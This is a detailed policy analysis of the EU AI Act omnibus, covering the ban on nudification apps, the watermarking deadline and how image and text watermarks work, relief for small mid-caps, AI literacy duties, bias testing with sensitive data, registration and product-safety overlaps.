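### The start date and the fines

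The ban took effect about four months after the omnibus became law. Article 5 has no approval procedure, so a provider can release an image generator without showing its safeguards to anyone, but it will need evidence of them if an authority asks. Euronews (2026) made the ban sound like a licensing scheme when it reported in May that all providers would have to prove by 2 December that their systems met the safety standards.

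The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, however, Article 99(6) of the AI Act uses the lower figure. A nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which may be less of a threat than an order to leave the market.

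Like the rest of the AI Act, the ban also covers providers outside the EU, under Article 2 as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though fines may be hard to collect from an anonymous operator abroad.

On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so companies started without final guidance. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that people and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and links to a complaint form for systems the AI Office supervises.

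The Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta that day under the Digital Services Act, not the new ban. Those questions may still do more in the short run than a fine against a small site. The Commission says users often reach the apps through app stores, and Mantzarlis found that the nudifier sites relied on mainstream companies such as Google and Cloudflare, and also found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 MEPs had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for national enforcement.

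### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

McNamara, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". A fair amount of uncertainty remains for general image generators, because Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99% of attempts greatly reduces the likelihood but still lets through 10,000 in every million.

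Parliament's word, "effective", was no more precise than the final law's wording. It might also have been harsher, since a company would have struggled to call a filter effective after users had publicly bypassed it. The final law at least takes into account what was technically possible and how the company responded.

The law ties the duty to the state of the art instead of setting a number or listing techniques, because filters and the methods for defeating them change within months. A fixed list would soon protect companies that used outdated techniques. The drawback is that companies have to guess what a regulator will accept. The final guidelines could reduce this uncertainty by describing how to test a system and what failure rate is tolerable. Until then, the makers of dedicated nudifiers gain little from the vagueness, because the purpose of their apps is enough to put them in breach.

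### Private users and criminal law

A more serious gap is that the ban on use probably does not cover a teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude of a classmate, because personal use does not make someone a deployer. It covers a blackmail business or a content studio, but private individuals are surely a large part of the demand.

This makes sense if the AI Act is seen as product law. A product regulator can readily take a dangerous tool off the market but is badly placed to investigate the teenagers who use it. The app's provider remains liable for what it sells them. But the ban on use therefore covers less than its wording suggests, and the victim has to rely on other laws against the person who made the image.

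Criminal law covers only part of this problem. The EU's 2024 directive leaves out images that nobody shares. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, sexualised deepfakes were not yet a separate offence in Germany, though the justice ministry was drafting a bill. Even a perfect criminal law would mostly apply after someone had made the image, and only if the victim found it.

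The research group AlgorithmWatch supported the new ban for a similar reason. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written during the talks, points out that the Digital Services Act and similar rules mainly address how such content spreads. The group also wanted a mandatory request for consent when a system depicts real people. The final law has a comparable requirement only for systems meant to produce intimate material.

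Someone who runs a nudifier business may commit a crime and breach Article 5 by the same act. Recital 15 allows prosecution but restates the rule that member states may not punish a person twice for the same conduct if the AI Act penalty is criminal in nature. Victims also keep their remedies under national law, such as claims based on privacy or the right to one's image.

### Models already in circulation, and lawful nudity

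No regulator can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The recital allows for this by limiting corrective measures to those that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Downloaded copies will still work even if the developer fixes the next version and withdraws the old one from its own page.

Someone who runs one of those copies privately at home may escape the ban, since no provider is offering a service and the user is not a deployer. This gap is smaller than it may seem, because running a model at home takes some skill and a decent computer, while anyone with a photo and a browser can use the big nudifier sites. Closing the sites would put the tools out of easy reach for most of their visitors, though determined users could still find another way.

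The ban could also lead companies to block more than it requires. According to Recital 14, the ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but is closely tailored. As written, the ban fits that description, because it does not cover nudes of invented people, artistic nudes that are not realistic, or anything to which the person depicted has consented.

A filter has a harder time telling these apart because it cannot detect consent and often cannot tell whether a photorealistic face belongs to a real person. A general-purpose provider that risks 7% of its turnover has a strong reason to refuse all realistic nudity, including a painter's reference picture or an illustration for a sex education class. The ban does not require it to allow such images. Companies were already free to refuse these requests, and some would have done so without the ban, but it gives them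 a stronger reason to.

The ban limits satire somewhat because it has no exception for mocking the powerful. A system may make a photorealistic nude of a president only with the president's consent, but a cartoonist may still draw the president nude.

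## The deadline for watermarking AI-generated content

The grace period for the AI Act's marking obligation ended on 2 December 2026, the day the nudifier ban took effect. Since then, every provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text has had to make the output detectable as AI-generated. Parliament had voted in March for a deadline in November 2026, and the Commission had proposed February 2027.

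### What providers and deployers each have to do

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format. The text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, requires their solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. How much a provider has to do depends on the kind of content, the cost and the state of the art, so a provider doesn't automatically break the law when somebody strips the mark from a picture. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

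According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, source code, short strings of numbers or letters, and output that only machines process need no mark. Tools that only help with standard editing are also exempt, though the limit of standard editing is hard to define. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) gives the examples of removing a blemish from a photo and using AI to raise its resolution.

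Deployers have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to tell people when they publish a deepfake. Suppose an advertising agency generates a realistic picture of a real mayor opening a nonexistent bridge. The generator's provider must embed a mark that software can read, but that hidden mark does not satisfy the agency's duty, so the agency must add its own label that people can see without special tools. If the agency asks for a dragon on the town hall roof instead, the provider must still mark the picture, but the agency doesn't have to label it, because nobody would take the scene for real.

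Private individuals are not deployers, so they can post the mayor picture for fun without a label. The AI Act then requires only the provider's mark to show the picture's origin.

Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Both labelling duties began on 2 August without a grace period.

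### How the marks work

An image file can carry text fields, called metadata, where a generator can record that AI made the picture. Anyone can edit an ordinary field, so some providers add a cryptographic signature, usually in a format called C2PA after the industry coalition that developed it. A detector reads the record and checks the signature, which shows who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since. This works well as long as the record is still there, but social media platforms often strip metadata automatically when users share a picture (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*). A file without a record could therefore be a real photograph or an AI picture that has passed through a social network.

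An imperceptible watermark is embedded in the content itself. In images, the generator changes pixels by amounts too small to notice, or starts from a patterned version of the random noise that many image models turn into a picture. In audio, the changes are too faint to hear. A detector searches for the pattern with a matching algorithm and often needs a secret key. The pattern remains when metadata is lost, but cropping, resizing or converting the file can damage it. A detector also recognises only the scheme it was built for, so a negative result from one company's detector doesn't rule out that another company's generator made the content.

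A watermark in plain text has to be in the choice of words. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) describe Google's method, SynthID-Text, in *Watermarks Without Verification*. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token, a word or part of one, from several plausible options. SynthID-Text draws several candidates, scores each using a secret key and the preceding words, and picks one through a knockout tournament that favours high scores. The text reads normally, but its average score is higher than chance would produce. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and checks the average.

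A simplified version shows why some text is hard to mark. Suppose the key gives every candidate word a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the higher-scoring of two candidates wins each place in the text. The winner scores 0 only if both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so marked words average 0.75 and unmarked words 0.5. But if the next word is almost certain, as after "the capital of France is", both candidates will be the same word with the same score, so the tournament changes nothing and the average stays at 0.5. Short passages are difficult too, because a few dozen unmarked words can have a high average by chance.

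A text watermark usually remains detectable after light editing. Rewording the whole text with another model weakens it considerably, and translation removes it. A letter that a person wrote and a chatbot polished may also carry the watermark, which can mislead readers into thinking AI wrote the letter.

Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. The provider calculates a short code from each output and stores it in a database, and a detector calculates the code for a suspicious file and looks for a match. YouTube finds copyrighted material in a similar way. Heavy editing can prevent a match, and the method cannot detect content that the provider never logged. It also raises a privacy concern because the provider must keep a record of what its users generate.

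### What tests have found

Before the obligation applied, most image generators did not mark their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used systems, generating at least two images with each, one from a harmless prompt and one from a prompt that asked for a deepfake. They then searched the files' metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors and read the providers' documentation.

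They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%, and five of those 19 marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, with Gemini using both. Only nine systems added a visible label, and in five of those the user could remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

Eight of the ten companies that built their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of those 40 were apps that ran on someone else's model. A developer's mark does not automatically carry over to such apps, so the app's provider may have to add its own. The true overall share could have been somewhat higher than 38%, because some companies keep their detectors private. The figure also predates the deadline, so it does not show how many providers comply now.

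Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of the SynthID-Text watermark on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 prompts and 364 programming problems, both with and without the watermark. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, then measured how many marked ones it caught.

| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| Prose, 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) | Detector caught 39% on both models |
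| Prose, 400 tokens | Detector caught 56% to 59% |
| Code | Detector did little better than chance |
| Quality of prose | No measurable loss |
| Programs that passed their tests | Three points fewer on Llama, no measurable loss on Gemma |

On these figures, a teacher could not rely on the detector to check a one-paragraph answer. Even with a 1% error rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. The poor result on code matters less because the Commission exempts source code from the obligation.

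The watermarks in commercial chatbots may perform better, because the test used a simple average, whereas Google's public release also includes a trained detector. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August that every Claude model released after 2 August would carry a mark based on the same method, which users could not switch off. Some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest, many of them worried that the mark would make Claude's code worse. The test suggests that this worry was mostly misplaced, but neither company has released matched samples with and without the mark, so outsiders cannot check the actual products.

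### The competing deadlines

The Council kept the Commission's proposal to give generative systems already on the market six extra months, while Parliament cut the extension to three. The amending regulation put the final date in a new Article 111(4) of the Act.

| Version | Deadline for systems already on the market | Extra time | Days after the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | None | 13 |
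| Parliament, March 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Three months | 105 |
| Final law | 2 December 2026 | Four months | 135 |
| Commission and Council | 2 February 2027 | Six months | 197 |

The last column counts from 20 July 2026, when the Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines explain whom Article 50 covers and what it exempts. The final grace period is four months under recital 38 of the regulation, and the dates confirm this, although some news accounts give three.

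The extra time applied only to systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026. Systems launched later had to comply from their first day.

### A July launch and a September launch

Suppose one company launched an image generator on 15 July 2026 and a rival launched a similar one on 15 September.

The company that released its image generator in July could leave its pictures unmarked until 2 December 2026. Parliament's version would have set the deadline at 2 November 2026, and the Commission's at 2 February 2027. Under all three versions, the company's rival had to mark every picture from the start. For eleven weeks, the same prompt could have produced a marked image in the rival's product and an unmarked one in the other.

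The grace period ended in December, but unmarked pictures made during it are still in circulation. The Commission does not expect anyone to retroactively label content from before 2 August. Article 111(4) does not seem to require it for pictures from the grace period either, since it sets a deadline for the system and does not mention its earlier output. However, an advertising agency that used a generator released in July to make a deepfake in October still had to label it visibly.

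It is less clear whether the July company kept the extra time if it replaced its model in October. Article 111(4) has no rule on design changes, and the "type and model" test in recital 39 applies only to the exemption for high-risk systems. An entirely new product would have needed marks immediately, but a small update probably would not have. This matters far less here than for a hiring tool, because no generator could stay exempt beyond 2 December.

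### The code of practice on marking and labelling

Article 50(2) does not specify a technique, so the Commission's AI Office organised a voluntary code of practice. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants and three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final version came out on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the obligation began. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate.

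Because no single technique is good enough for content that may spread online, the code calls for providers to mark most content with at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. If one is lost, the other may survive. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only one layer because it cannot carry metadata. Fingerprinting is optional.

Providers who sign the code also agree to preserve marks. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, if a user uploads a picture with recognisable metadata, the system should keep that metadata in the edited version where technically feasible. The provider's terms of use must forbid deliberate removal of marks. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories must also test their marking and detection before they release a system.

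Each provider must offer a way to detect its marks, normally free of charge. Providers may limit access to text detection to verified experts, because the results are less reliable. At present, a fact-checker who finds a suspicious image has to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either with a shared standard for sending queries to the right detector or with a public signpost in the content that points to it. The Commission had proposed the same date for the marks themselves.

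Some companies already share technology. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and ElevenLabs among Google's partners in building trust across platforms. If many large providers adopted the same watermark, fact-checkers would have fewer detectors to try, though small apps and modified open-weight models could still lack it.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. By 18 November there were 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or Amazon. Not signing is not a breach, because companies may comply in other ways. But in the tests by Rijsbosch and colleagues, xAI and Midjourney marked their images with metadata alone, which would fall short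 of the code's two layers of marking.

For companies that sign the code, authorities will mainly check whether they follow it. Other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate and may receive more requests for information. Unlike a harmonised standard, though, the code gives no presumption of conformity, as recital 41 of the amending regulation confirms.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, found the second draft of the code too weak on privacy, the chain of provenance, open-weight models and public reporting. It argued that data protection law alone would not settle what personal information signed metadata may contain. The final code partly addresses this objection by encouraging providers to leave out privacy-sensitive details, but it still relies on data protection law where such details are necessary or a user asks for them.

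### How much time was reasonable?

The main argument for a longer grace period was that the instructions came late. When Parliament voted in March, neither the final code nor the guidelines existed. Earlier, when only a first draft of the code was available, an article on the legal site Mondaq had questioned whether companies would have time to implement it. Adding a watermark can mean changing how a model generates its output, and a company that rents the model for its app may have to wait for the supplier. Recital 38 similarly refers to giving providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market".

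The case against a grace period was that the obligation had been in the Official Journal since July 2024, and many of the largest providers were marking images before the code of practice was finished. The grace period covered nearly all the popular generators, because they were already on the market, so each extra month added a great deal of unmarked content. Grok's account on X, just one system, had published a large amount of content in nine days.

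Without a grace period, an existing service would have had to shut down or break the law. A newcomer in September had no grace period despite having received the same late guidance, which may seem unfair, but it could build marking in before launch or launch a little later.

The large developers probably did not need the full four months for images, given what they already had in place. Small app developers had a stronger case for the extra time, since few of them were marking anything in 2025 and many depended on another company's model. Giving only small companies more time would have fit the problem better, but Article 111(4) set the same date for every provider.

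## Relief for companies: small mid-caps, staff training, bias testing and registration

Unlike the watermarking deadline, some parts of the omnibus take a company's size into account. The original AI Act gave some relief to SMEs, which have fewer than 250 employees, but none to companies that had just outgrown that limit. The omnibus extends part of that relief to small mid-caps.

### Companies that have outgrown the SME definition

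A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide by ACT, an industry group that lobbied for the change. The EU has about 38,000 of them, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the bill. Recital 6 of the EU's amending regulation describes them as growing faster and innovating more than SMEs but having similar trouble with paperwork.

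Small mid-caps benefit most clearly in technical documentation, where they can now use the simplified form that the Commission has to design for SMEs. They still have to cover every element on the Act's list, but in less detail. Outside assessors must accept the form.

The original Act already required a provider's quality management system to be proportionate to the size of its organisation, so the omnibus changes little by naming SMEs and mid-caps as particular cases. Article 63, which allows simplified compliance with parts of the system, used to cover only microenterprises, meaning companies with fewer than ten employees. It now covers SMEs of every size, but not mid-caps. The Commission had proposed including every SME without conditions, but the final law keeps the old condition that the company has no partner or linked enterprises, so a ten-person firm with a subsidiary does not qualify.

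### What a company of 600 people could be fined

The AI Act's maximum fines are a fixed amount or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, the maximum is the lower of the two. The new Article 99(6a) extends the lower maximum to mid-caps, but only for fines under paragraphs 4 and 5 of that article, which excludes the paragraph 3 fines for banned practices.

Suppose a company has 600 employees and a turnover of €120 million.

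| Breach | The two limits | Maximum before | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice, such as selling a nudifier | €35 million or 7% (€8.4 million) | €35 million | €35 million |
| Most other duties, such as those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% (€3.6 million) | €15 million | €3.6 million |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% (€1.2 million) | €7.5 million | €1.2 million |

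The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would have given mid-caps the lower figure in all three rows, so this company would have risked at most €8.4 million for a nudifier. There is a decent case for denying mid-caps the lower figure for banned practices, since a company doesn't need leniency to avoid something it may not do at all, but SMEs still get it. A company with 240 employees and a turnover of €45 million risks at most €3.15 million. If it grows into a mid-cap, its maximum jumps to €35 million, which is not the "smooth transition" promised in recital 6. Actual fines would probably be much lower, because member states must consider a mid-cap's economic viability when they set penalties.

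The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) mentions critics who doubt that any of these measures will outweigh the advantages of the big technology companies. The critics are surely right, since the Commission itself estimated the documentation saving at about €2,000 per mid-cap, which is too little to help a company compete with Google. But the measure was only meant to make obligations increase more gradually as a company grows.

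KIBV (2026), a German AI association, praised the mid-cap relief but feared that larger companies would use contracts to push compliance work onto smaller providers that lack the capacity and control to do it. The final law does not forbid such contracts, but it makes it easier for a small provider to get help from its suppliers. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and assistance it will give, and authorities can now fine it for failing to do so.

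### Sandboxes and tests in the real world

The omnibus also lets the AI Office set up a regulatory sandbox for the whole EU, which the Commission plans to do from 2028. The Commission's bill gave SMEs priority access. According to the European Parliament's summary of its March position, Parliament added mid-caps. The final law also includes them.

Few mid-caps are likely to benefit, because the EU sandbox takes only systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. A company of 600 people that rents a language model from an unrelated developer for its hiring tool would normally have to apply to a national sandbox instead. Only SMEs have priority there, because the omnibus did not amend the article that grants it.

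Other changes affect companies of every size. A provider that tests with real users as part of a sandbox project can put the sandbox plan and the testing plan in one document. Data protection authorities must be involved when a project uses personal data. Outside sandboxes, the original Act allowed real-world testing only for Annex III systems. The omnibus extends this to AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. For cars, aircraft and some other products, each member state may decide whether to allow such tests, but must adopt a framework of safeguards before it does. The Commission had wanted to set the conditions for these tests through voluntary agreements with interested governments.

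### Staff training

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has applied to almost every company that uses AI at work, including a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot. The original wording, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Parliament and the Council added this duty to the Commission's original proposal during their negotiations.

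The European Commission wanted to remove companies' duty to train staff. Its main complaint was that nobody knew what "sufficient" meant and that each market surveillance authority could decide for itself. It had surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to apply parts of the Act early. Of those who answered the question, 54% said the uncertainty had cost them extra money even though they already trained their staff.

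The survey is thin evidence, with 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees, and all from companies keen enough to have signed a voluntary pledge. It is also better evidence that the duty was vague than that it should be dropped, because the Commission could have explained in guidance what level was sufficient.

Parliament kept the AI literacy duty but softened it, and the final law follows Parliament's version almost word for word, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that Parliament also wanted practical guidance from the Commission. The final law requires the Commission to publish examples of how to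 comply.

An employer might have forty recruiters, half of whom finish a course still believing that the hiring tool's scores are always right. Under the old wording, an authority could have asked why the employer hadn't achieved a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new wording, the employer has a good defence if the course suited the recruiters and the tool. This makes the duty easier to meet, even with training that leaves staff misunderstanding the tool.

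The omnibus did not change Article 26's stricter rule for staff who oversee high-risk tools, so the softer duty in Article 4 matters most for everyday tools such as chatbots. The Act's list of standard fines does not include Article 4, so penalties generally depend on national law. However, the AI Office can now fine companies it supervises for any breach of the Act, including a breach of Article 4.

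### Sensitive data and hidden bias

The General Data Protection Regulation generally bars companies from processing data about a person's health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. But a company may need this data to check whether its AI system discriminates.

Suppose experienced recruiters have judged 1,000 applicants to be qualified for a job, and the hiring tool shortlists 700 of them.

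| Qualified applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a disability | 800 | 600 | 75% |
| With a disability | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **700** | **70%** |

Without data on disability, the provider sees only the bottom row, where no problem is visible. Removing mentions of disability from the CVs might not help, because the tool may be marking down employment gaps, which illness often causes. After retraining the tool, the provider would need disability data again to check whether the difference had gone. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so testing for bias against women is legally simpler.

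The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data, and only when "strictly necessary". The Commission proposed to let all providers and deployers use it and, as businesses had asked, to lower the test to "necessary". Parliament accepted the wider group but restored the strict test, as does the final Article 4a. For the newly included companies, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The recital gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits.

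Even the Commission's version allowed the use of sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The word "strictly" probably has the most effect on how much data a company may collect. If health data from 2,000 volunteers would reveal the problem, a provider would struggle to justify asking all 50,000 applicants for theirs.

Article 4a also sets these conditions:

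- The company must limit re-use of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see it, and the company must document their access.
- No other party may receive it or have access to it.
- The company must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
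- Its records must explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The ban on sharing complicates bias testing for hiring tools, because employers hold the applicants' data and the provider builds the tool. On a plain reading, an employer cannot send its applicants' health data to the provider for testing. Including deployers lets the employer run the test itself and report the result, 75% against 50%, without passing on anyone's records, though a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful test.

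The permission also became available sooner. It used to be among the high-risk requirements, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest. It is now in Article 4a, in the Act's opening chapter, and already applies, so providers can use it to look for bias before the high-risk rules require them to.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, influenced the argument over how strict the test should be. They delivered a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, and Parliament's stricter conditions were in line with it, according to the GALA law blog. The strict test protects people from companies that might use bias as an excuse to gather sensitive data. It may also discourage cautious companies from testing, particularly because Article 4a does not oblige the newly included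 companies to look for bias.

### Registering systems outside the high-risk class

Under the original Act, a provider that used the Article 6(3) exemption from the high-risk class had to document its reasoning and register itself and the system in the EU's public database, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* explains. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement but keep the documentation, which authorities could ask to see.

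But an authority can only ask about a system it knows exists. A provider might describe its tool as sorting CVs by language when the tool also pushes weaker candidates down the list. If the tool is registered, an official or a journalist can find it and question that description. Otherwise, the description stays in the provider's files until somebody complains, and a rejected applicant may never learn that the employer used the tool. A dishonest provider might not register at all, but registration should help expose providers that have misjudged their systems.

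The final law keeps the simpler registration that Parliament restored. A provider no longer has to summarise why it considers its system exempt or list the member states where the system is available. It must still give its name, the system's name and purpose, and the condition for exemption it relies on. The public can therefore see that a provider claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. Authorities can still request the full assessment. The summary was probably the most useful part of the form for outsiders, and it can't have taken long to write, since the provider has to document its reasoning anyway.

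### How the Commission calculated the savings

On the day it published the bill, the Commission advertised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 for its new digital measures as a whole, in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). The €297.2 million to €433.2 million it estimated for the AI bill is an annual figure, made up as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Saving per year | Outcome |
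|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler documents for mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| Later start for high-risk rules | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million | Adopted with fixed dates |
| No training duty for companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Rejected, softer duty kept |
| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Rejected, shorter form kept |
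| More supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Adopted with changes |

The training duty accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total. The number of companies comes from Eurostat data, which show that 13.5% of the EU's 1.65 million companies with at least ten employees use AI. The average cost of €1,000 per company is a guess. In the AI Pact survey, 36% of respondents put their extra cost between €0 and €10,000 a year, and others put it higher. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms would train their staff anyway. Those reasons are sensible, but if the true average were €300, the saving would fall by more than €150 million.

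The mid-cap figure seems to contain a mistake. The Commission starts with 38,000 companies and cites an AI use rate of 41%. It then assumes that a third of the users also develop AI and that the high-risk requirements affect a tenth of those. This gives about 520 companies, but the Commission's figure is 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41% rate. With the rate included, the saving is about €1 million a year.

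The 34% for the later start also comes from the AI Pact survey, which asked how much the lack of standards would raise costs. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Averaging the answers gives 34% if the first group counts as 80%, the next two as their midpoints, and those without an answer as zero. Leaving out those without an answer would give 57%, so the estimate may be too low. But the saving lasts only while the standards are missing.

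The Commission estimated that registration would take each company two and a half hours of work, at €40 an hour. By restoring the duty to register, Parliament gave up a saving of €100 per company and less than €150,000 across the EU. Such a small saving is a weak reason to hide up to 1,485 providers' claims from the public.

Parliament gave up much more in estimated savings by keeping the training duty. If the softer version costs companies as much as the old one, the savings in the table shrink to between €74 million and €210 million a year, nearly all from the later start dates. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because companies no longer have to worry about what "sufficient" means.

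*AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called the bill's substantive amendments "modest" in February, before Parliament restored any duties. The Commission's figures support that description for the documentation and registration changes, but they do not cover bias testing, the sandboxes or the quality management shortcuts. The Commission thought 7,000 more companies could use those shortcuts but did not estimate how much each would save.

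## AI in products that already have their own safety laws

Besides requesting shorter forms, DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU in the same February paper to regulate AI in medical devices and comparable products through those products' own safety laws, instead of applying the AI Act to them directly. Parliament voted in March to do this for every product law on the Act's main list, but the final law does it only for machinery.

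### One insulin pump, two laws

Manufacturers object that the AI Act overlaps with safety laws they already follow. The maker of an insulin pump's dosing software, for example, must already follow the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has its own rules on most of the subjects the AI Act covers.

| Subject | Medical device law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to patients and users | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
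| Evidence | Clinical evidence that the pump is safe and works | Representative training data, examined for bias |
| Documents | Technical file on the pump | Technical documentation on the AI system |
| Use | Instructions and labels | Automatic logs and a design that allows human oversight |
| Company procedures | Quality management system | Quality management system |
| After sale | Monitoring, and reports of serious incidents | Monitoring, and reports of breaches of fundamental rights |
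| Outside assessment | A notified body checks the pump | The same check also covers the AI requirements |

A notified body is a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the job.

The maker can do much of this work once. Even the original Act let it keep a single technical file and build the AI checks into its existing risk and quality systems. Recital 37 of the European Union's amending regulation states that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". This is slightly overstated, since under recital 5 a product law may sometimes already give the same protection. Still, the overlap is smaller than it appears from the two columns. Most of the new work concerns training data, logs and human oversight, which medical device law covers only in general terms.

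The outside assessment may be the bigger practical worry. The pump's notified body needs to be competent in AI as well as medicine. The omnibus temporarily lets existing notified bodies assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for a separate AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. According to Recital 18, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would run out six months before the pump's AI duties begin. A manufacturer whose notified body is still waiting for its designation then could have trouble getting the pump assessed.

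Some medical software, such as a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, is high-risk by both routes. Under the omnibus, the provider of such software follows the assessment procedure in medical device law. The start date is less clear, although IPN assumed that the earlier date, in December 2027, would apply to some medical devices.

### Annex I's two lists

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into Sections A and B. Until July, Section A listed twelve laws, covering machinery, toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on blood and other samples). The AI Act applies directly to high-risk systems in these products, alongside each product's own law.

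Section B originally listed eight laws, on civil aviation, cars, motorcycles, tractors, ships' equipment and railways. Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in these products, and none of its core requirements do. Instead, the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product's own law. Until it does, a carmaker has none of the Act's high-risk duties for an automated braking system. On a literal reading of Article 2(2), the Act's fines don't apply to that system either, which leaves enforcement to vehicle law.

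This indirect route depends on careful drafting. The original Act required the Commission to consider the AI requirements when making aviation rules, but it omitted several of the articles under which the Commission makes them. The omnibus adds the requirement to seven more articles. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the amendments, treats this as a technical correction, as the recital does. The problem was small, but it took two years to fix for one product law, and Parliament wanted to use the same route for twelve more.

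### What Parliament voted for

The side-by-side table *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* reproduces Parliament's March text, which deleted Section A and moved all its laws to Section B. Twelve new articles, 110a to 110l, amended the product laws one by one in nearly identical words.

Under these articles, the "relevant" core requirements of the AI Act would count as essential requirements of the product's own law. The Commission could amend those essential requirements through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. For high-risk AI, it could not go beyond what the AI Act required.

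For the insulin pump, the effect would have been roughly this:

| Duty | AI Act applied directly | Parliament's March text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, oversight, accuracy | Required | Required through medical device law, where "relevant" |
| Quality management and storage of logs | Required | Only what medical device law requires |
| Monitoring after sale | Required | Only what medical device law requires |
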